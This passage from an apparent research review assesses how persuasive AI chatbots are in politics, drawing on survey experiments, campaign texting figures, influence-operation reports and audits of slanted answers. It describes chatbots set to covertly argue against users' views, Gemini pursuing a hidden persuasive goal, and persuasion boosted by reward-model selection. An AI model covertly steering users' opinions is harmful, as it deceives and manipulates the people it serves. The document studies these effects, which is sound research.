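These figures do not show that each added fact would gain a persuader 0.30 points. The fast AI made 25 more claims than the slow one and gained 4.2 more points, or 0.17 per extra claim, which suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones. Coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, up from roughly three, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made 12. Humans may persuade more with each claim, or the number of claims may partly reflect something else, such as a better command of the subject. The slowing experiment changed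 waiting time, length and the number of claims together, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same instructions to use information. The instructions appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 20.3 people in 100 with them and 17.4 without, but they reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0. The researchers also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change, while urging people to act, for example by calling their representative, had the strongest. It is uncertain whether urging action caused the change, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call when the person has already been persuaded.

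Claims therefore explain AI's lead over human writers in the British experiments fairly well, but explain the differences among newer models much less well. Lin and colleagues tested the idea another way, by forbidding the chatbot to use facts. Chen and colleagues doubt that this isolates the role of facts, because the ban could make a model worse at conversation generally.

### Model size, training and personal data

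The figures above would soon be out of date if persuasiveness grew with model size as quickly as some other abilities have. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others (*PNAS*, 2025) compared single messages from 24 models with messages by humans. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) already matched the human writers. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, among the most capable models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than humans.

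Model size matters more in conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with 1.59 points more persuasion. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had refined in their own ways, it was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. If the overall trend held, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 points on a base of 10.6.

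The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two are thought to be equal in size, so the difference must come from post-training, the stage after initial training in which a company shapes how the model behaves.

The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it. A small model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Training open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant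 effect. A group without access to the best systems can therefore make up much of its disadvantage by using a reward model.

Personal data matters less than early results suggested. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or a human, and in some conditions gave the opponent demographic information about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than the human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. The paper also reports this as an 81.2% increase in the odds, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. This does not mean that 81% more people changed their minds. The comparison is also between a personalised AI and human opponents, so the figure combines any benefit of personal data with any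 benefit of using GPT-4.

The *Levers* experiments measured the effect of personalisation separately. Some models received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it, and some methods added nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to a base of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Even a chatbot without personal data learns about people from what they type, so demographic facts may add little. The experiments did not test the effect of knowledge built up over months of private conversation.

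### Which estimates changed

| Estimate | Earlier result | Later result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over human persuaders | No average difference in studies up to May 2025 (Hölbling and colleagues) | 4 to 8 scale points (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Up |
| AI's lead over a campaign advertisement | Not significant (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) | 6.8 percentage points on immigration (Chen and colleagues, 2026) | Up |
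| AI's lead over humans in a quiz | 7.6 percentage points for Claude (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) | Not significant overall for DeepSeek (2026 version) | Down for AI in general |
| Benefit of personal data | Personalised GPT-4 beat humans in 64.4% of decided cases (Salvi and colleagues) | 0.43 scale points (*Levers*) | Down |
| Benefit of a larger model | Little, for single messages (*PNAS* study) | 1.59 scale points per tenfold increase, in conversation (*Levers*) | Up, but unclear for leading models |
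| Benefit of instructions to use facts | 2.29 scale points (*Levers*) | None overall (Chen and colleagues, 2026) | Down |

Only Schoenegger and colleagues revised their own paper. The other changes come from new experiments that differ from the old ones in several ways at once. For example, the earlier comparisons with humans often used older models and single messages, so their null results were not good evidence about conversations with newer systems. The drop in the estimated effect of personal data is easier to interpret, because the later experiments had far more participants and directly compared personalised with unpersonalised AI.

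There is therefore good reason to lower forecasts of mass manipulation that depend on microtargeting, which means tailoring arguments to each voter's data. There is much less reason to lower estimates of the immediate effect of an openly persuasive conversation with an AI. That effect is now larger, relative to both advertisements and skilled humans, than the early studies suggested.

### From opinions to actions

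*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking with an AI, whereas all of these attitude studies ask people what they think. Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the chatbot urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control groups talked with an AI about something neutral. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

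The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of a bonus payment. When they could later redirect a donation to another charity, the share who kept it with the original organisation was 11.3 percentage points higher than in the control group. In the fundraising experiment, which collected for Save the Children, AI raised giving by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

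The chatbots that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first petition experiment (five models, each with three types of conversation), the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

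Of the eight strategies, the information strategy was the most effective at changing attitudes and the least effective at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2. How much participants felt they had learned correlated closely with the effect on attitudes (0.87 in the first experiment) but had no clear relation to signing.

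These correlations compare conditions, so they do not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. The correlations are also imprecise. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the range is even wider. The researchers can say that attitude effects were a poor guide to behaviour in their experiments, but a moderate relationship could still exist.

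One explanation is that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. The effects on attitudes came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the effects on signing came mainly from people who already did. Facts may persuade a sceptic, but a supporter who has never signed anything needs a prompt and a link. Election campaigns also need both, since they can try to win over their opponents' voters or get their own supporters to the polls. A study that measures only opinions would miss mobilisation.

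This weakens the case for using the attitude experiments to predict behaviour. The finding that facts persuade best may not hold for actions, and AI's lead over debaters might be larger or smaller if the experiments measured signatures instead of attitudes. The donation experiment is some evidence that AI's lead over people extends to behaviour, because AI beat the canvassers there too. However, it used concrete facts about what a donation achieves, while the attitude experiments used arguments about a policy.

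### What paid attention and small stakes leave open

Simon's objection that participants were paid to talk applies to most of these experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded people who failed a check of whether they were engaging with the task. We therefore cannot infer from the results what happens when a voter opens a campaign's chatbot, reads half a reply and leaves.

The bias could be in either direction. People who start a political conversation with a chatbot without being paid may be curious and open to argument, or they may want to test it or defend a settled opinion.

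Payment may also make people more willing to give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this does not explain their attitude results, because a small part of AI's effect was still measurable months later. A signature with a real name is stronger evidence than a rating, but people were still in a study when they decided whether to sign, and their conversation partner had just spent seven minutes asking them to.

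The actions also required little of participants. Signing took a name and an email address, and the donations came out of small bonuses that the researchers provided. Giving 21 pence more of that money is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment from one's own bank account. Lin and colleagues measured stated voting preferences rather than actual votes. Hackenburg and colleagues list vote choice, large or recurring donations, vaccination and dieting among the outcomes that researchers still need to test.

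The first petition experiment included one task that required some effort. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click raised more money for the organisation. People who had talked with the persuasive chatbot made 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. One tedious task is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to expect smaller effects on actions that require more effort.

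## How many people can be drawn into a conversation

Participants in a survey experiment agree to take part before the chatbot's first message arrives, and researchers usually pay them. A campaign, however, starts with a list of strangers. Its message has to reach a person's phone, the person has to notice it and reply, and the conversation has to last long enough to make an argument. Most people drop out along the way, and AI helps with only some of these steps.

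Early figures from the 2026 US midterm elections suggest that most AI campaign texts don't lead to a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Vector Political, a firm that texts voters with AI on behalf of campaigns, sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. The figures come from the company and count people who replied, whether or not they changed their minds.

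### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Sending texts was cheap long before chatbots. In August 2008, Barack Obama's campaign texted 2.9 million people that Joe Biden would be his running mate, according to Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024). In 2022, Americans received an estimated 15 billion political texts, or about 50 per phone. Vector's 3 million would have been one in 5,000 of those. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human still writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over once someone replies.

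Text message delivery depends on phone companies and phone makers. US carriers require organisations that text in bulk to register, and political senders must also verify their identity. iPhone owners can filter texts from unknown numbers into a separate list, a feature Apple expanded in 2025. Making a model more persuasive does not help its texts get past these controls.

Voters who do receive the text may ignore it. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, published by Campaigns & Elections, reports that many feel so overwhelmed and annoyed that they have begun to ignore campaign texts. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, says texts still have one advantage over social media posts, which is that they stay on the phone and do not depend on an algorithm to show them. Convos, another AI texting firm, has its clients open with a sentence, an introduction and a question.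 AI can help write such openings, but rival campaigns have the same tools, and voters do not have more attention to give when they receive more texts.

The savings come after somebody replies. Convos says its system answers within 30 seconds, in any language. At 15 minutes each, Vector's 35,000 conversations would take one volunteer, handling them one at a time, more than four years of full-time work. Face-to-face canvassing costs even more and cannot feasibly reach many groups, so in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot as a canvasser on social media. AI removes a limit on how many conversations a campaign can hold, but this matters only if the campaign gets more replies than its staff and volunteers can answer.

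### What the midterm counts measure

It is unclear from Vector's figures what the firm counts as a conversation. In July, Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told KERA News that about 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. A few talk to the chatbot for hours. By then the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had more than 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

If each of those texts went to a different person, Santalucia's percentages imply 125,000 to 250,000 replies and 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges. The firm's count falls in the range for long exchanges, so by "conversation" it may mean an exchange of ten or more texts. But campaigns often text the same person repeatedly. If everyone on the list received five texts, the firm would have contacted only 500,000 people, and 25,000 to 50,000 of them would have replied. The firm could then be counting a single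 reply as a conversation, and the share of people who answered would be at least four times the share of texts that got an answer.

A count from Wisconsin is easier to interpret because it includes the number of people contacted. During the state's 2026 Supreme Court race, the group Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, in support of candidate Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 people responded. That is about 0.9% of those texted. Deseret News (2026) describes the same effort as more than 10,000 "conversations" in less than three weeks. This count would include people who only asked "Who is this?" along with people who argued for an hour, and some replies may have been insults or requests to stop.

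None of these counts has a control group either. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about one participant in twenty still held a changed view a month later. If all 35,000 of Vector's conversations had worked as well, they would have changed about 1,750 people's minds on a policy, spread over many races. The real number could be far lower, because people who answer a text while waiting for a bus may give it less attention than paid participants do.

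A campaign could find out whether its messages had any effect by leaving a random part of its list uncontacted and surveying everyone afterwards. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment of this kind, in which Kousser and colleagues tested conventional messages on roughly 148,000 voters around Houston. A statistical model had identified these voters as conservatives likely to distrust election administration. For about a month before the election, half of them received videos, texts, television spots, display advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections. A survey of about 6,400 people found no increase in trust. A chatbot might do better, since these were static messages to a sceptical audience, but a campaign can't tell from a vendor's reply count whether it does.

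### Recruiting through advertisements

In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants from Prolific, Chen and colleagues (2025) independently tested whether people accept a persuasive message. Participants talked with a chatbot, watched a persuasive video or watched a video on another subject. In the first experiment, the median participant in a chatbot conversation wrote four messages and about 100 words.

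The researchers used the Meta advertisements behind their cost estimates to test whether people would enter a conversation at all. Of the 8,253 people who saw the version that offered $1, 102 typed at least one statement and 73 typed at least two, so more than a quarter of those who started left after a single message.

The version without payment cost about twice as much to run and produced only 55 conversations. If both versions cost the same per viewer, around 17,000 people saw the unpaid one and about 0.3% of them typed anything. Offering a dollar would then have nearly quadrupled that share. These estimates are rough because advertising prices on Meta vary with the audience and the day.

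| Attempt | People or texts | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector's midterm texts | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000, of uncertain length | About 1.2% |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Meta advertisement with $1 payment | 8,253 viewers | 102 of at least one statement | 1.2% |
| Same advertisement | 8,253 viewers | 73 of at least two statements | 0.9% |
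| Meta advertisement without payment | About 17,000 viewers (estimate) | 55 of at least one statement | About 0.3% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the advertisement's rate leaves out everyone who never saw it, while the texting rates include people whose phones filtered the message or who deleted it unread. Still, in each case a stranger offered to talk about politics, and roughly one in a hundred people or fewer accepted, though the share for Vector could be higher if it texted the same people many times.

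Chen and colleagues found larger effects in their later experiments with newer models, but they again recruited participants from Prolific, so the results don't change the estimate of how many people will talk.

### Aversion to AI outreach

Take-up might be low partly because people dislike hearing from a machine. In 2024, Ohio congressional candidate Matthew Diemer tried an AI system that phoned almost 1,000 voters in five minutes. He says in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* that nearly all of them hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer. But nobody made the same calls with a human voice for comparison, and people hang up on human callers too.

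Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, made that comparison using written scenarios. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign that took the opposite position and wanted to talk. The description randomly varied whether the other party would be a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

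Using AI made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part. The difference was 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in the United Kingdom, and the confidence intervals rule out a drop much larger than 0.2 points. But using AI raised people's intention to avoid future campaign contact by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.50 in the United Kingdom, or about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered the outreach's acceptability ratings by more than half a point in both countries and worsened opinions of the organisation behind it.

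An open intention to persuade had similar effects. It raised avoidance by 0.42 points in the United States and 0.56 in the United Kingdom, and it slightly lowered willingness to take part, although the American drop of 0.18 could be due to chance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that AI and persuasion together would put people off more than the sum of their separate effects. They found the reverse in the United Kingdom, where AI raised avoidance by about 0.7 points when the campaign offered information and by about 0.3 when it tried to persuade. People who already object to a campaign's purpose may react less to its use of AI.

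A campaign that switches to AI might therefore get as many replies to its first text as before but fewer to later ones. Other campaigns may bear part of that loss, since participants said they would avoid campaign contact in general. If so, each campaign has little reason to hold back from using AI.

The experiment measured reactions to an imagined encounter. Average willingness was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, just below the middle of the scale, while about one in a hundred voters replied to real texts in Wisconsin. Stated willingness is therefore a poor guide to how many people will reply, though the comparison between a human and an AI may still hold. The setting may also exaggerate the hostility, because every participant imagined an opponent on an issue they cared deeply about, whereas real campaigns often text undecided voters or their own supporters.

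Some people may prefer talking with an AI. In the United Kingdom, the more participants avoided political conversations, the higher their willingness to talk with an AI was relative to their willingness to talk with a human. The American result was in the same direction but was not significant. The founder of the startup that Campaigns & Elections profiles also says that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting with an AI. He sells the product, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but a person who dreads arguing with a neighbour could well find a chatbot easier to talk to.

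Aversion to AI also seems to matter less once a conversation is under way. In the first of their 2025 survey experiments, Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as an AI and another claim to be human, and the two changed people's views equally. But the participants had already agreed to take part, so the result cannot show how many voters would have left when the chatbot introduced itself as an AI.

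### The audiences of covert operations

Covert operators can avoid this aversion by posing as ordinary people, but they still have to find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several operations whose accounts the company banned. One group of accounts, linked to Rybar, a Russian network that publishes on social media, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. The comments then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to come from different parts of the world.

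In the operations the report covers, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The same people made them with the same tool, so access to AI cannot explain the difference. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more. A language model can write an account's posts but cannot supply its followers, so an operator has to build, buy or steal a popular account and then keep the platform's moderators from removing it.

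In the largest operation in the report, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI concludes from these that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. These numbers measure labour and equipment but don't measure how many real people read the posts. Even a view may mean only that someone scrolled past.

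Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations, from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor sample for estimating a typical operation's audience. Both companies can also report only the operations they caught, and the Chinese operation ran partly on models installed on its own computers, where no AI company could monitor it. The small audiences in such reports are some evidence that cheap text does not automatically attract readers, but they cannot rule out a larger, unnoticed operation.

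One operation in OpenAI's report, a romance scam, did draw people into conversations. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements for an invented dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human workers and more automation took over. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this.

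The chatbot made the first conversation cheap, but the scammers still paid for advertisements to start it. They also offered something the men wanted. A political campaign rarely offers people something they want, which may explain its low take-up better than any dislike of AI.

### People who already use chatbots

The main reply to this evidence is that nobody needs to recruit people who already use a chatbot. They open it for help, and some of them ask about politics. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

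Princeton CITP (2026), a university centre for technology policy, reports that estimates of how many American adults use AI for elections range from 8%, in a Pew survey, to 40%, in a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. It attributes the gap to how the surveys asked the question. A Yale study found 36%, but that was among participants who used a chatbot every week.

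The Yale figure is the easiest to reconcile with Pew's 8%, because it is a share of chatbot users rather than of all adults. If half of all adults use chatbots and 36% of those users ask about elections, then 18% of all adults do. The true share is probably lower, and so closer to Pew's, because many users open a chatbot less than once a week and presumably ask it about elections even less often.

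The 40% is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It would mean that four out of five chatbot users had asked about an election, although only 42% say they use chatbots to search for information at all. The question probably covered more than deliberate chatbot use. Someone who searches for a candidate and reads the AI-written summary above the results has, in a sense, used AI for election information, and 65% of Americans say they see such summaries at least sometimes. More people will also say yes to a question about ever using AI than to one about using it regularly. The lower figures are therefore the better guide to conversations with a chatbot, while 40% may be reasonable for any contact with AI-written election information.

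Even 8% of American adults is about 21 million people, some 600 times as many as had a conversation with Vector's chatbots. A hundred firms of Vector's size would together reach only a sixth of those 21 million. People who worry about scale therefore have a much stronger case about assistants that millions already use than about campaign chatbots.

But the 21 million people did not agree to a debate. Many may have asked where to vote or what a ballot measure would do, and a single question during an election year is enough to count. A campaign cannot enter those conversations unless it finds a way to influence the assistant's answers. Whoever controls the assistant can influence them, but the effect per conversation from the survey experiments does not apply here, because the chatbots in those experiments argued for one side throughout.

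Search summaries have a still larger audience, and readers have to do even less. They can read a summary without replying to it or deciding to use AI. As with an advertisement, though, a reader who disagrees cannot get a reply.

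## Influence during ordinary chatbot use

An assistant that people already consult can influence them through the answers they ask for, without starting an argument or saying anything false. Suppose someone asks whether free buses would help her city. The assistant could describe a city where ridership doubled and omit one where the buses became overcrowded. It could frame the policy as "free transport" or as "a taxpayer subsidy". If it remembers that she owns a shop, it could tailor the answer by emphasizing customers who arrive by bus.

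A chatbot can influence a user without giving a false or even a poor answer. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 12 AI models 33 medical scenarios, with or without a drug advertisement just before each one. The models selected the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it. The advertisements did not make the models more likely to recommend drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so a patient who checked the advice would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

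However, the experiment included no patients. It measured a slant in answers, but not whether that slant changed what people later thought or did. It may not, because readers skim, disagree or already hold the view. Many studies of chatbot bias also measure only the text of the answers.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla measured the change in people over two months of use. He randomly assigned the 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

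- One group had the custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy.
- Another had an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group had an unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points, which is about as much as the conversations in Chen and colleagues' survey experiments did. It is therefore hard to explain the covert chatbot's small effect by saying that the participants were unusually difficult to persuade.

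The paper's abstract gives these averages without their margins of error. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, a simple comparison between two of them would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.085 standard deviations, which would put the covert effect between −0.05 and 0.12. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow that range, and dropouts would widen it. The true effect may be zero or three times the estimate, but even 0.12 is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

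The timing may also have favoured the open conversation, which came after the period of ordinary use. Its effect was probably still fresh when participants answered the final questions, whereas some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old.

### Few relevant exchanges or weak arguments

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and the abstract does not report how often that happened. Someone who spent eight weeks asking for recipes and help with emails would have received no persuasion but would still count in the average. If the chatbot affected only the people who raised the topic, its average effect on them equals the overall average effect divided by their share of the group.

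| Share of participants who raised the topic | Effect on those participants, in standard deviations | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |

What the small average effect shows depends on how many people raised the topic. If everyone did, covert arguments barely work. If one person in ten did, they work about as well as open ones, and the average is small only because people seldom discuss this policy with a chatbot.

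Princeton's audits of ChatGPT give a rough idea of how common political conversations are. After the 2026 midterms, Princeton CITP had participants ask ChatGPT what it could tell about them from their past conversations. ChatGPT reported conversations about politics, elections or government for 50% of them, compared with 41% in an audit just before the election. Participants lived in states with close Senate races, and some had probably used their accounts for much longer than eight weeks. A single economic policy should come up less often than politics in general, so the bottom half of the table seems more plausible than the top. But Kalla's chatbot may also have started arguing when users complained about rent or prices, which would have given it many more chances to do so.

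There are also reasons to expect covert arguments to be weaker. A chatbot asked for help with a budget has to provide it, which leaves less room for factual claims about policy. The user may also read only the numbers. In an open conversation, every message is about the policy, and people may rate the policy differently partly because they can tell which position the chatbot is arguing for.

Participants may also have noticed the slant and resisted it, though the abstract does not report how many did. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of suspicion in a survey experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%, and the people who saw it pushed back more. The same reduction would lower Kalla's open effect from 0.36 to about 0.26. Noticing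 the slant themselves may anger people more than a warning does, but suspicion alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Experiments that assign the topic give some idea of how well indirect persuasion works when everyone is exposed to it. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes one in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with help from a slanted AI. Their views moved towards the AI's position, whether researchers had set it to lean left or right, and shifted more than the views of people who saw similar suggestions as static text. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* also reports measurable shifts in some beliefs when Gemini pursued a hidden goal.

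These results make it unlikely that covert arguments are always weak. Kalla's effect was probably small in large part because few exchanges were relevant, though weaker arguments and fading could account for the rest. If Kalla kept the transcripts, he could settle the matter by comparing only the people in each group who raised the policy. Some people with the unmodified chatbot must also have raised it, and the covert chatbot could not have influenced anyone's first mention of it, so this comparison would give the effect of the covert arguments themselves.

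### Summaries of history and search results

People often ask a chatbot or a search engine for a summary and read it without replying. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such summaries can change opinions even when nobody has told the model to take a side. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each participant read either Wikipedia summaries or GPT-4o summaries in one of three versions: default, liberal framing or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

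Readers of the default summaries gave answers 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than readers of Wikipedia did, which would be about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The deliberately liberal version had twice the effect, at 0.28 standard deviations, and the conservative version moved opinion by 0.13 toward conservative views.

The default result is less certain than the overall figure implies. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the liberal version had a significant effect in all three. The comparison also depends on Wikipedia, which is familiar but not perfectly neutral. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, a press release on the study, suggests that such modest effects "could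 compound" with frequent use. The experiment did not test this, since each person read the summaries once.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to ordinary chatbot use because its participants had conversations. It reports that models shifted participants' views when researchers told the models to argue a side. When the same models only gave information, they had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. A model's own leanings may therefore have little influence in conversation, even if they affect readers of some summaries.

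Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, so people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, with four emphasising benefits, four emphasising harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only benefits or only harms.

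The summary contained only information already on the page, and people who saw it spent about as long reading as people who didn't. It still moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations when it gave only the benefits and 0.27 when it gave only the harms. This is good evidence that selection and omission can change minds, because the omitted half of the case was available a few lines away.

The summaries affected intentions and policy views less consistently than attitudes. Summaries of harms changed what people intended to do by 0.21 standard deviations and their views on policy by 0.23, but summaries of benefits changed them by only 0.09 and 0.04, which could be due to chance. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not clearly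 on intentions or policy views.

A 100-word summary moved attitudes about seven times as far as Kalla's eight weeks of covert argument. But everyone in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw the page, could not click through to anything else, and answered questions straight afterwards. People probably also have less settled views on raw milk than on economic policy. The results apply to a search engine whose summaries are one-sided, whether by design or by accident. They do not measure the effect of the summaries that search engines actually produce, which may cover both sides.

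### Answers that depend on the user

Assistants can also slant their answers differently for different people. When its memory is on, ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Just before the midterms, Princeton CITP had 160 users in five states ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With two answers per setting, the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told whether memory was on.

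With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Memory moved 19% of answers at least a full point towards the user's side and 14% at least a full point away, so most of the large differences cancelled out. Some of the slant came from emphasis and order. Democrats, for example, saw the Republican candidate named first in 48% of answers with memory and 56% without. Memory did not make the cited websites lean further to either side.

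Among the 167 participants in the audit after the election, the shift towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both analyses are preliminary.

The 0.10 in Princeton's audit can't be compared directly with Kalla's 0.034, because Princeton's standard deviations describe the spread of slant among answers and Kalla's describe the spread of opinions among people. Princeton's researchers did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. A generous estimate would assume that a completely one-sided answer, three points from neutral, moves a reader as far as Kalla's open conversation did, and that the effect is proportional to the slant. A slant of 0.08 points would then move opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 150,000 people in each group to detect such an effect reliably.

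The lean shared by all users' answers may matter more than the slant personalised through memory. On a set of news questions repeated in both audits, answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side, roughly ten times the shift due to memory. Part of this lean could come from the events themselves or from the leanings of the AI judges. But if it influences people, it pushes them all in the same direction. Personalised slant pushes Democrats and Republicans apart, which could increase polarisation while barely changing an election result.

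Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate to vote for in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. A week after the vote, when the questions asked whom the user *should have* voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616. Half of those 34 answers came with memory off, so personalisation does not explain the increase. The end of the election or the change to the past tense might explain it.

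Chatbots recommend candidates much more often to people who explain their views. According to *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat on the Yale study of weekly chatbot users, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations where someone asked for a choice after sharing their political positions. Claude did so in 40%. Princeton's questions mentioned a single priority, such as the cost of living, and allowed no follow-up. An audit of single questions can therefore miss much of the advice people receive in longer conversations. The Yale study did not test whether the recommendations were accurate or politically slanted, and a recommendation that matches someone's stated positions may just help them vote as they already wished to.

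### Other topics and longer use

Kalla's covert chatbot had to change a political opinion that the user had not asked about. On many other topics, people ask a chatbot what to do, and its answer can affect their behaviour without changing any strong belief. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics and their explanations for rising prices largely unchanged.

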